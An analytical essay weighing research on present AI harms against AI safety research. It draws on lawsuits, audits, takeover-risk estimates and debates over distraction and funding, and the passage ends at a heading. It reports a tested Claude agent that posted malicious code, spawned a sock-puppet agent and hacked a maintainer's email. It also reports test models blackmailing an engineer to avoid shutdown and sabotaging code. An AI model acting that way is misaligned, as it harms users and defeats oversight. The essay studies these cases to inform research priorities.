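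This may be changing. The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, and by November 2026 it had a new commissioner, a bigger budget and a research division, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The firm was advising its clients to list the hiring tools they use. The law could still do some good, but there is little sign that it did in its first two years. *Null Compliance* argues that researchers cannot tell whether discrimination has gone up or down under it.

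Another gap in Local Law 144 is that its audits cover race and sex but not age. Consumer Reports' *New Research* mentions a tutoring company that settled a federal case over software that allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An audit under the law would not have caught this.

If the law worked well, employers would be paying for much of what the graduate planned to do, and her own audits would add little. As things stand, they would add more. They would also answer a different question, because an impact ratio compares whoever happened to apply, while the matched candidates that Gao and colleagues invented differ only in their names. But she should not count on her findings to improve hiring if they could do so only through a law like this one.

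### Chatbots and teenagers

Some present harms are much newer. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their allegation that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it. They say ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, helped people plan violent attacks and coached some, including teenagers, to harm themselves. The News International's *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety and mental health* (2026) reports two further claims, that ChatGPT fosters emotional dependence and that OpenAI misled parents. Florida had sued in June, and dozens of private cases are under way. OpenAI replies that its protections for young users lead the industry and that no system can be perfect.

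If the allegations are true, these are the harms that the case for present-day work describes. But a lawsuit concerns what happened to particular people, so it does not show how often a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, or how many of those teenagers would have come to harm anyway. A funder needs both numbers to compare this problem with others.

It is also unclear what has helped. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards and parental controls, in August 2026, two months after Florida sued. The launch is not evidence that teenagers are safer. The threat of litigation may have contributed to it, but the company may have planned the product long before.

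The design of Gender Shades would suit this problem quite well. Researchers could hold the same scripted conversations with several chatbots while posing as 14-year-olds, publish how often each named product gave a harmful reply, and repeat the test after the next update. This would miss harm that builds up over months of private conversation. To study that, researchers would need the companies' own records, much as Obermeyer and colleagues needed the hospital's.

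The states would probably have sued without any help from academics, because a similar strategy had already won $942 million from Meta. An extra researcher could add evidence about which safeguards work, since a court that orders a company to change its product cannot easily find out which change would protect anyone.

### Justice, identifiable people and responsibility

The graduate could accept that the safety project would do 14 units of good and the hiring audits only 10, and still choose the audits for reasons that do not depend on how much good each does.

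One argument for working on present harms appeals to justice. Bristow and colleagues describe much of this work as egalitarian or prioritarian. Egalitarians object to inequality itself, and prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Suppose a benefit to a badly-off person counts three times as much. If all the good from the audits goes to badly-off people, it is worth 3 × 10 = 30. If a fifth of the safety project's good goes to them, the project is worth 11.2 + (3 × 2.8) = 19.6. On these assumptions, the graduate should do the audits.

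However, a large enough benefit can outweigh the multiplier. A safety project that does 100 units of good beats the audits even if none of that good goes to people who are badly off. It is also far from obvious that safety research neglects the powerless. Poor people tend to have the least protection in a disaster, and people who are not yet born cannot vote, sue or call a hotline.

Discrimination may also be wrong apart from the damage it does. An applicant rejected because of her race has a complaint even if she finds a better job the next day, and no multiplier on the damage accounts for this. But her complaint is against the employer, and perhaps against a government that allowed the discrimination, and it is hard to see how she has one against a researcher who spent the year on another problem.

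Another reason is that present harms happen to identifiable people. If a teenager is hurt after talking to a chatbot, the family can ask for help, but nobody will ever know whom a small reduction in the risk of extinction saved. Many people feel the family has a stronger claim. Yet an unknown victim suffers just as much as a known one, and most people think governments should fund vaccination even though nobody can say whose lives it will save.

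Research on present harms also mostly helps unknown people. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names, but they could not identify the Black applicants who would lose interviews as a result. Giving priority to identifiable people is therefore a reason to work as the family's lawyer rather than as an auditor of AI models.

The appeal to responsibility is stronger, at least for some people. According to Bristow and colleagues, those who put present harms first tend to think that developers have a lot of control over what their technology does and should answer for it. The argument is that a field that has sold faulty products should repair them before it moves on. This is a good argument for Optum, or for an engineer who chose to predict cost. It is weaker for a graduate who has never sold anything, and when academics repair a company's product without pay, as Obermeyer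 and colleagues were doing, the company bears less of the burden than it should. And if belonging to the field is enough to create a duty, the duty must also cover whatever dangerous systems the field is building now, where it would be better to prevent harm than to repair it.

### Known and speculative benefits

People who prefer to work on present harms often say they would rather do some good for certain than gamble on doing a lot. For the graduate, that means choosing a fairly safe 10 units from the audits over a one-in-ten chance of 140 from the safety project.

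Such caution makes sense for someone's pension, but less for work meant to help others. If 1,000 graduates each took the gamble, about 100 would succeed, and together they would do 14,000 units of good, against 10,000 from 1,000 sets of audits. The people they help have no reason to care whose project it was. This reply holds only if the projects succeed or fail independently. If they all depend on today's models resembling later ones, they could all fail together, making the gamble as risky for the whole group as for one graduate.

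A better argument for caution is that the one-in-ten figure is probably too high. There is no record of prevented extinctions from which to calculate it, and Bristow and colleagues report the complaint that people who worry about catastrophe assign probabilities without evidence. A funder who picks the most promising of many uncertain projects will tend to pick ones whose promise somebody has exaggerated. A modest correction may change the ranking. If the real chance is one in fifteen, the safety project is worth about 9.3 units, and the audits rank higher.

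But evidence that a harm exists does not show that research will reduce it. The evidence that the health-care algorithm was biased is excellent, but there is little evidence that patients got better care afterwards. So the 10 units for the audits should be corrected too, though probably by less, since similar studies have at least changed some products. Requiring a proven record would also rule out any work to prevent something that has not happened before. For those who expect a catastrophe, working only on present harms is like "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". Weak evidence justifies lowering an estimate, perhaps by a lot, but not setting it to zero.

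### The value of finding out

Another advantage of working on present harms is that researchers can often find out within a year or two that an approach has failed, and then try another. Suppose there are two ways to reduce a harm, each with a 50% chance of working, and one that works does 20 units of good a year. A researcher who picks one and never learns whether it works can expect 30 units over three years. If she can see the result after the first year and switch without loss, she can expect 40, because she has a 50% chance of getting 60 from her first choice and a 25% chance of getting 40 from her second over the remaining two years.

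In the work on face analysis, later tests showed that companies neglect whatever nobody has audited, so auditors now have good reason to vary the tasks without warning. Local Law 144 is a less encouraging example. Researchers published evidence of its weaknesses within a year of its start, but the agency did not agree to improve its procedures until after the comptroller's review in December 2025. Such evidence leads to change only when someone is both able and willing to act on it, and the people who find it often aren't.

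Feedback can also mislead if it measures the wrong thing, as the accuracy checks on Optum's algorithm did. A hiring auditor who looks only at impact ratios could report steady progress when employers had merely stopped recording who applied.

Only some projects on current harms have this advantage. The graduate's hiring audits will have it if she can repeat them after the companies respond, and if she measures something that matters to applicants. If she audits a model once and moves on, she may never know whether anyone fixed it, and a safety experiment that gives a clear answer in six months would teach her more.

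## The case for putting safety research first

Many people who would put safety research first accept that AI already does harm. They argue that something far worse may be coming. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls a summary of the hypotheses that he and his colleagues at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of safety research, were investigating: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". In full, the argument is:

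1. Advanced AI may cause a catastrophe, such as people permanently losing control of AI systems.
2. The loss would far exceed all the harm AI does now.
3. Research can make the catastrophe less likely.
4. There is little time left to do that research.
5. So the next researcher or dollar should go to safety research.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, even if all the premises are true, because one more researcher may reduce the danger so little that she would do more good elsewhere.

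### How likely, and how soon

Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would "call the shots" and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

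A few days later, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of a takeover within a year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers pressed on without precautions that slowed them down. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current course.

Part of his reason is the speed of AI progress. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. The rest is that training rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping anyone. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) retells his example of a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When people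 got in its way, it created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code, and it hacked the maintainer's email.

Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that it was "not unreasonable" to put the chance of human extinction at 10%, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Christiano gave a similar figure for a different outcome. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, which is a weaker claim than that everyone would.

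Six days before the interview, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out a very different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They too call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Narayanan and Kapoor published an earlier version of this view, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, comparing AI to electricity and the internet.

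The main disagreement is about how much a very capable system can do without people's cooperation. Clinical trials will slow AI's effect on medicine, because a new drug has to pass them even if an AI designed it. Such bottlenecks would do less to slow a system that breaks into computers, and the agent in the British test acted without waiting for anyone's approval. Christiano's timescale, however, depends on AI taking over much of AI research, and a computer can check a mathematical proof more easily than it can check open-ended research. If agents start to produce open-ended research that experts accept, that will remove one of the better reasons for expecting more time.

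Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe from past cases. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that experts disagree about how a catastrophe would unfold and what numbers to put into a model of it, which makes such models hard to use for setting priorities. Surveys are of limited help, since the experts polled for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted a $100 billion loss as catastrophic. But the case for safety research can hold even if the risk is much lower than Christiano estimates. If the risk is 1% rather than 10%, the expected loss is a tenth as large, but the potential loss is so enormous that this may still exceed the expected loss from anything else on the list.

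A short deadline is awkward for our graduate, who has three years to give. Suppose each year there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives and her results come too late to matter. The chance that a three-year project finishes in time is (2/3)³, or about 30%. So urgency favours work that produces results within months, and it favours people who already have the skills and the access.

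Christiano's own most urgent request, however, is that AI companies stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. Otherwise, a company that slowed down for safety might lose its lead to whoever had stolen its methods. He admits few people share this view. Anyone who does might reasonably conclude that the next dollar should go to computer security.

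### What a catastrophe would cost

The more cautious version of the argument counts only people now alive. There are about 8 billion of them, so a project that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley use this reasoning in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) to conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, of the kind governments use for road safety, already justifies spending much more on catastrophic risks.

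The other version counts future generations. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposed that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives, all of which extinction would prevent.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that in today's most important decisions, the best option is the one with the best effects on the far future. One of their examples is AI safety, where they suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would lower the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000. Their main estimate of the expected number of future lives is 10²⁴, so every $100 would do as much good as saving a trillion lives. With an estimate of only 10¹⁴ lives, $100 would still do as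 much good as saving 100.

The table shows how much the average cost per life saved by a hypothetical $10 million safety project depends on whose lives count.

| The project lowers the probability of extinction by | Counting people now alive | Counting Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $1,250 | $0.001 |
| 1 in 100 million | $125,000 | $0.10 |
| 1 in 10 billion | $12.5 million | $10 |

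For comparison, the best health charities save a life for something like $5,000, and American regulators will accept a cost of more than $10 million per life saved. If only present people count, the project in the top row beats the charities, the middle one falls short of the charities but passes the regulators' test, and the bottom one is poor value. So a funder has to know roughly which row a project belongs in. If future people count, the projects in every row beat the charities, and the estimate hardly seems to matter.

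The two versions also imply different priorities among catastrophes. The cautious version counts only present people, so a disaster that killed 99% of them would be almost as bad as extinction. Someone who takes this version should therefore care a lot about engineered pandemics that leave survivors. Such a disaster would be far less bad than extinction if future generations also count, because the survivors could rebuild. On this longer view, people should care more about permanent harm, including a takeover that kills nobody but leaves people with no say in what happens next.

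### Tiny probabilities

Many people distrust the right-hand column. Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-ten-billion chance of saving 10¹⁶. The gamble has the higher expected value because it saves a million people on average, but it will almost certainly save no one. By the same reasoning, the promise of a large enough prize can outweigh any ordinary good deed. Philosophers call the willingness to accept all such gambles fanaticism. The standard example is a mugger without a weapon who promises his victim a fantastic reward in exchange for her wallet. However little she trusts him, he can promise a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

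An obvious remedy, ignoring probabilities below some threshold, also has odd results. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a person who starts with a guaranteed good outcome and is offered a series of trades. Each trade makes the prize vastly larger but very slightly less likely. If each one cuts the probability by 1%, about 2,300 trades bring it down to one in ten billion. Each trade looks like a good deal, so a person who rejects the final gamble has to say which trade she would have refused.

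The charge of fanaticism against safety research is fair only if the field as a whole has almost no chance of helping, as in Pascal's mugging. If 10,000 researchers together lower the risk by one percentage point, each lowers it by one in a million on average. Each voter likewise has only a small chance of deciding an election, yet nobody thinks voting is fanatical. Safety researchers often reply instead that a 10% risk isn't tiny, which is true but slightly beside the point, because the charge concerns the chance that a given project makes the difference.

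At very small probabilities, error is a bigger problem than fanaticism. An estimate that a project lowers the risk by one in ten billion is close to a guess, and the project could just as easily raise the risk by the same amount. If nobody knows whether the project helps or harms, placing a higher value on the future doesn't strengthen the case for it.

### Thorstad's arithmetic

The philosopher David Thorstad grants his opponents their method and attacks their sums, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), and *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*. In his simplest model, every century that people survive is worth v, and the risk of extinction in each century is r. The expected value of the future is then

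v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries, because extinction will probably come soon even if people survive this century. If safety research cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged, the value of the future rises to v(1 − r + fr)/r, a gain of exactly fv. Removing this century's risk entirely (f = 1) is therefore worth one extra century, whatever r is, which is a great deal but far less than 10¹⁶ lives.

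People who estimate the value of the future by assuming it lasts as long as possible leave out the risk of extinction in every century after this one. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving Bostrom's billion years, or ten million centuries, the average risk must stay below about two in a million per century. That is hard to reconcile with a warning of a 10% risk in a single year. Thorstad adds that future populations may be much smaller than the Earth could support, since birth rates tend to fall as people get richer.

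The usual reply is that the present is unusually dangerous, and that the risk will drop for good if people survive it. If the risk falls to one in a million per century, people who get through this century can expect about a million more on average, so lowering this century's risk by one percentage point adds 10,000 expected centuries. Some people expect a well-behaved superintelligence to bring about that drop by protecting everyone from other dangers. Thorstad thinks the reasons for expecting a drop are weak. But someone who gives it only a 1% chance would still expect 100 centuries from that percentage point, so the dispute about Thorstad's calculations is partly the same as the dispute about small probabilities.

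None of this affects the version of the argument that counts only people now alive, because their lives all fall within the present century or so, which Thorstad's model includes in full. So a person can agree with him completely and still think safety research is an excellent use of money, provided it works well enough.

### Whether safety research lowers the risk

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models loss of control of AI as a monthly hazard, the chance that it happens in a given month if it hasn't happened yet. If the monthly hazards add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ. The next table applies this formula to research that cuts H by a tenth.

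| Probability of catastrophe without the research | With it | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3% | 10.2% | 1.1 |
| 75.0% | 71.3% | 3.7 |
| 95.0% | 93.3% | 1.7 |

The same research achieves the most when the outcome is uncertain. Someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain has less reason to fund a modest improvement than someone who thinks it is only likely. But *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges that nobody has measured the effect of safety research on the hazard, so the one-tenth figure had to be invented.

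Researchers can measure how models behave in tests. In one set, Anthropic's models act as agents in fictional situations where they could reach a goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, different kinds of extra training and recorded how often it misbehaved. They measured the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

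| Extra training | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples like the tests, in which the model resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, with the model's ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most interesting because the model only advises someone else about a dilemma in those examples, but has to act in one in the tests. It seems to have learned something general, and it also did best on a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. Before training, Kutasov and colleagues had a model rewrite each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, and without this step the rate was 19%.

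Training on examples like the tests improved test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on the separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues point out that this is risky, since developers lose a warning sign while the problem remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations unlike those it was trained on, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

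By December 2026 the evidence was still mixed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, states that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey opens with another worry, that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so developers may catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes. In July, Anthropic had published four case studies in which leading models from several developers did things like sabotage code and help with fraud.

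Lindsey's statement and the May results are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found one kind of training that carried over and another that didn't, and nobody could have told which was which from the original tests alone. That is decent evidence that careful research improves the behaviour of current models, but much weaker evidence about superintelligence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, explains why he considers current models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Several approaches with lower odds could still be worth funding together.

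### Safety research can be futile too

Critics could say that companies would have done the useful part of safety research anyway, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint that they ignore AI ethics. Kutasov and colleagues were Anthropic researchers fixing Anthropic's product, and the company had an obvious commercial reason to pay for the work, because customers don't want an assistant that blackmails them. If an outside funder had paid instead, Anthropic might have spent its own money on something else.

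AI systems are also starting to do this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents off with the humans' ideas didn't improve their results.

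Eight hours is not long, and Anthropic notes that the tests are only stand-ins for real misbehaviour and nobody has checked whether the gains last through a lot of further training. But a graduate who plans to spend three years reducing failures that existing tests already measure should expect to add very little. The agents succeeded because they could use a test to measure their improvement, so a person can probably add more where no good test exists yet.

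Some research mainly makes AI more capable, and Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call it "safetywashing" when someone presents a gain in capability as a gain in safety. To detect this, they gave many models a range of general ability tests, combined the results into one capability score for each model, and checked how closely the models' results on popular safety tests followed that score. Results on many of the safety tests followed it closely, so a company could improve its "safety" results on those tests just by building a bigger model.

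This needn't involve any dishonesty. Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, hardly set out to speed up the AI race. RLHF taught models to follow instructions and refuse some dangerous requests, but it also helped turn them into popular products, and the income paid for more powerful models. Field reports that Hinton and Christiano now describe the technique as a temporary band-aid, and it is hard to say whether it has made the world safer overall.

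If a safety project can raise the risk as well as lower it, the argument for safety research can also count against it, because the enormous value at stake multiplies the harm of a project that brings dangerous systems closer as well as the benefit of one that makes them safer. A biased hiring audit might waste a year, but it can't do damage on that scale.

### What safety researchers publish

A funder who gives to "AI safety" in general pays for whatever people in the field do, so the makeup of that work matters. In *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. They counted 2,182 papers on AI safety. The annual number rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when safety papers outnumbered AI ethics papers for the first time.

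| Topic | Safety papers |
|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 761 |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) | 422 |
| Alignment training | 398 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising models more capable than the supervisor) | 113 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 |
| Control | 2 |
| Biological risk | 1 |
| Other topics | 460 |

Silva and Oduro count the topics from scheming to biological risk as research on catastrophic risk. Together they make up 28 papers, or 1.3%.

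The 1.3% figure almost certainly understates how much of the research aims to prevent catastrophe. Many people study interpretability because they hope to catch a model that is planning something terrible. If all the papers on interpretability, alignment training and scalable oversight counted, the share would be about 60%. Silva and Oduro also left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, and a lot of safety research appears nowhere else. *Teaching Claude Why*, for example, is a post on a company blog. But because the share could be 1.3% or 60% depending on how one interprets the researchers' hopes, the label is a poor guide to what a paper will do for anyone.

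Silva and Oduro argue instead that the field's idea of catastrophe reflects whose harm its researchers take seriously. None of the 2,182 abstracts names Black communities, and only 11% mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of those on ethics. Someone who counts every life equally can accept part of this argument, because it is a reason to ask who would suffer most in each scenario. They can still think extinction is worse than discrimination, since extinction would kill Black people too.

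Their figures on evidence are harder to dismiss. About 94% of the safety papers rely on automated measurements, and under 1% use evidence from systems that people are using. Obermeyer and colleagues needed real patients' records to find the bias in the health-care algorithm. Safety researchers can't observe a catastrophe in advance, but they could study many more of the smaller failures already happening.

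### Choosing projects instead of a label

The argument for safety first is about lowering the probability of a catastrophe, so it supports a project only to the extent that the project lowers that probability. Suppose again that a catastrophe would destroy a million units of good, so that lowering its probability by one in 100,000 is worth 10 units. The three invented projects below could all be called safety research.

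| Project | Good from lower risk | Harm from faster AI progress | Chance that nobody else would do it | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a known fault in a popular chatbot | 50 | 0 | 10% | 5 |
| Detect plans that a model does not write down | 20 | 0 | 75% | 15 |
| Make AI agents more reliable on long tasks | 60 | 80 | 50% | −10 |

The net value is the benefit minus the harm, multiplied by the chance that nobody else would do the work. The graduate's hiring audits, at 10 units, are worth more than the chatbot fix and much more than the work on agents, but less than the detection project. The detection project has the highest net value, although it started with the smallest benefit of the three alternatives.

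People in the field already make judgements like these about their own work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind gave up on ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models. It now picks problems it is well placed to solve and checks its progress by experiment. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has likewise moved towards work it expects to matter within 18 months. A funder who chose projects by their label would have been happy to keep funding the research both teams had spent years on.

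The same premises also support work that few people would call AI safety research. Kapoor and colleagues regard alignment as one defence among several, and they consider the most neglected to be resilience, society's ability to withstand damage and recover from it. A hospital that can keep treating patients after a cyberattack is safer whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI system, even if nobody has solved alignment. Resilience would be far less useful against the sort of takeover Christiano describes, in which resistance is hopeless. How much additional funding it should get therefore depends on which catastrophe the funder is trying to prevent.

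## Whether the agendas compete or help each other

Safety research and work on present harms could compete for attention, money or researchers, but competing for one does not prove that they compete for the others. For example, two fields might recruit from the same university departments but seek funding from different donors.

### Attention

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give the fullest version of the distraction argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), written soon after leading AI scientists signed a statement that preventing extinction from AI should be "a global priority". They point out that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study a limited number of risks, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so public debate tends to gather around a few topics. If extinction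 becomes one of them, Richards and colleagues expect privacy, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers to get less attention. They think this would be a bad trade because they consider extinction by a rogue AI very unlikely. But they don't want research on extinction risk to stop, and they expect some of that research to bring immediate benefits.

Time and money are limited, so an extra bill about extinction has to displace something, but that could as easily be a bill about farm subsidies as one about biased software. Anyone arguing that the agendas compete needs a reason to think that AI's present harms in particular will get less attention.

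Richards and colleagues have a stronger argument when they say that rules written with a superintelligence in mind could get in the way of other rules, a conflict that would remain even if everyone had unlimited attention. Their example is a limit on releasing AI models and training data to the public. This might keep a dangerous system from people who would misuse it, but it would also make AI less transparent and could protect monopolies. It would have prevented the experiment on the wording of job postings, which relied on six models that anyone can download.

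Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a more hostile version of the charge in Scientific American in 2023, accusing AI companies of publishing "pseudoscientific research reports" that divert regulators' attention to imaginary dangers.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues break the distraction argument into steps. Critics blame talk of existential risk for four things: hype and investment, the influence of technology executives, companies that discuss future risks instead of present ones, and politicians who legislate for future AI. For each, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it has happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation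 than talk of existential risk. As for politicians, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, and most of their points are good. One of them, Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter calling for a pause, so he is hardly neutral. The California example shows that concern about present harms survived the debate about extinction, but the state might have passed more of those bills without that debate. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that there may be some trade-offs. The British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk, which they consider natural for an international meeting. But a summit has a fixed number of sessions, and each one on extinction could have covered something else.

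Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on members of the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others saw five about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style between groups.

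Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, on a five-point scale. The next table gives their effect on ratings of *immediate* harms. The last column is the probability of getting a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

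| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

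Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only one that is clearly more than chance. The exception, a fall in perceived impact in May, just missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 and did not recur in the larger June experiment. So there is little sign that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or misinformation. In all groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

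The experiments can't show much about legislators or grant-makers. A participant can give both kinds of harm a high rating, but a committee with time for one hearing on AI has to pick a subject. Hoes and Gilardi also chose which headlines people saw, whereas much of any distraction probably happens earlier, when an editor prints a story about extinction instead of one about hiring software. And reading five headlines is not much like following years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see human qualities in AI, similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A better test would give legislative staff the same headlines and then ask them to divide ten hearings among a list of topics.

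In *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* (2021), the blogger Scott Alexander asks why people argue that one worry distracts from another when they discuss AI, but hardly ever when they discuss anything else. He points out that nobody says worrying about police brutality distracts from worrying about police who fake evidence. If anything, each scandal makes people readier to believe in the other. Borrowing terms from economics, he calls two worries complements if more of one increases demand for the other, and substitutes if more of one reduces it. Most pairs are neither, because they have so little to do with each other. He thinks it would be odd if the near-term and long-term risks of AI were the only two substitutes in the world.

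Environmentalists often make a similar complaint, that enthusiasm for capturing carbon dioxide distracts from the need to emit less of it. Their example suggests that one worry displaces another when the advocates of the two are rivals. Supporters of carbon capture and supporters of rapid cuts are often political opponents, while people who campaign against police brutality mostly campaign against faked evidence too. When the advocates are rivals, a success for one cause gives its advocates more status and television time, which they use to promote everything else they believe. Someone who thinks that people worried about extinction are wrong about most things then has a reason to resent their success, even if the two causes never compete for a single hearing.

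Alexander himself illustrates the problem. In *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, the post before, he called short-term and long-term work on AI "naturally aligned" and saw no reason to disparage one to promote the other. He then admitted that he tends to disparage much of the research on narrow AI risks, and did so in the same post.

### Money

People who think safety research is a waste often assume that its money could go to reducing present harms instead. Alexander thinks they misunderstand where the money comes from. He gives the example of the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports long-term AI research to prevent existential catastrophes. If it lost faith in that research, it would probably spend the money on preventing nuclear war or pandemics. The opportunity cost of one of its safety grants would then be a project of that kind, rather than work on present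 harms such as auditing hiring software.

Likewise, a civil-rights foundation that gave up on audits would probably turn to housing or voting rights. So a safety researcher who persuaded it that AI ethics is futile would get none of its money, and might leave job applicants worse off.

If a critic talks a donor out of a $1 million safety grant and 10% of the money goes to research on present harms instead, that research gains $100,000 and the other $900,000 goes elsewhere, perhaps to something useless. The critic would usually find it easier to approach a donor who already cares about discrimination. Alexander makes a similar suggestion to the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose article prompted both posts. Acemoglu was worried about AI and unemployment, so Alexander thought Acemoglu might have more luck diverting money from other efforts against unemployment.

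Sometimes the trade-off is real. Alexander mentions disability, where a charity or government agency with one budget may have to choose between research on cures and support for disabled people now. A national science agency with a fixed budget for "trustworthy AI" is in the same position, and so is a company with one team for everything that might go wrong with its models. In these cases, each safety project may well mean one fewer audit.

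Such budgets matter more than they did in 2021, when Alexander could describe the money for long-term AI research as coming from a few committed donors. AI companies now do much of the research themselves, and there are new donors who have not decided what they care about. Both fields can reasonably compete for these donors. The opportunity cost of any particular grant therefore depends on what its funder would otherwise have done with the money, and the funder's past grants are usually a better guide to that than what its critics write.

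### Researchers

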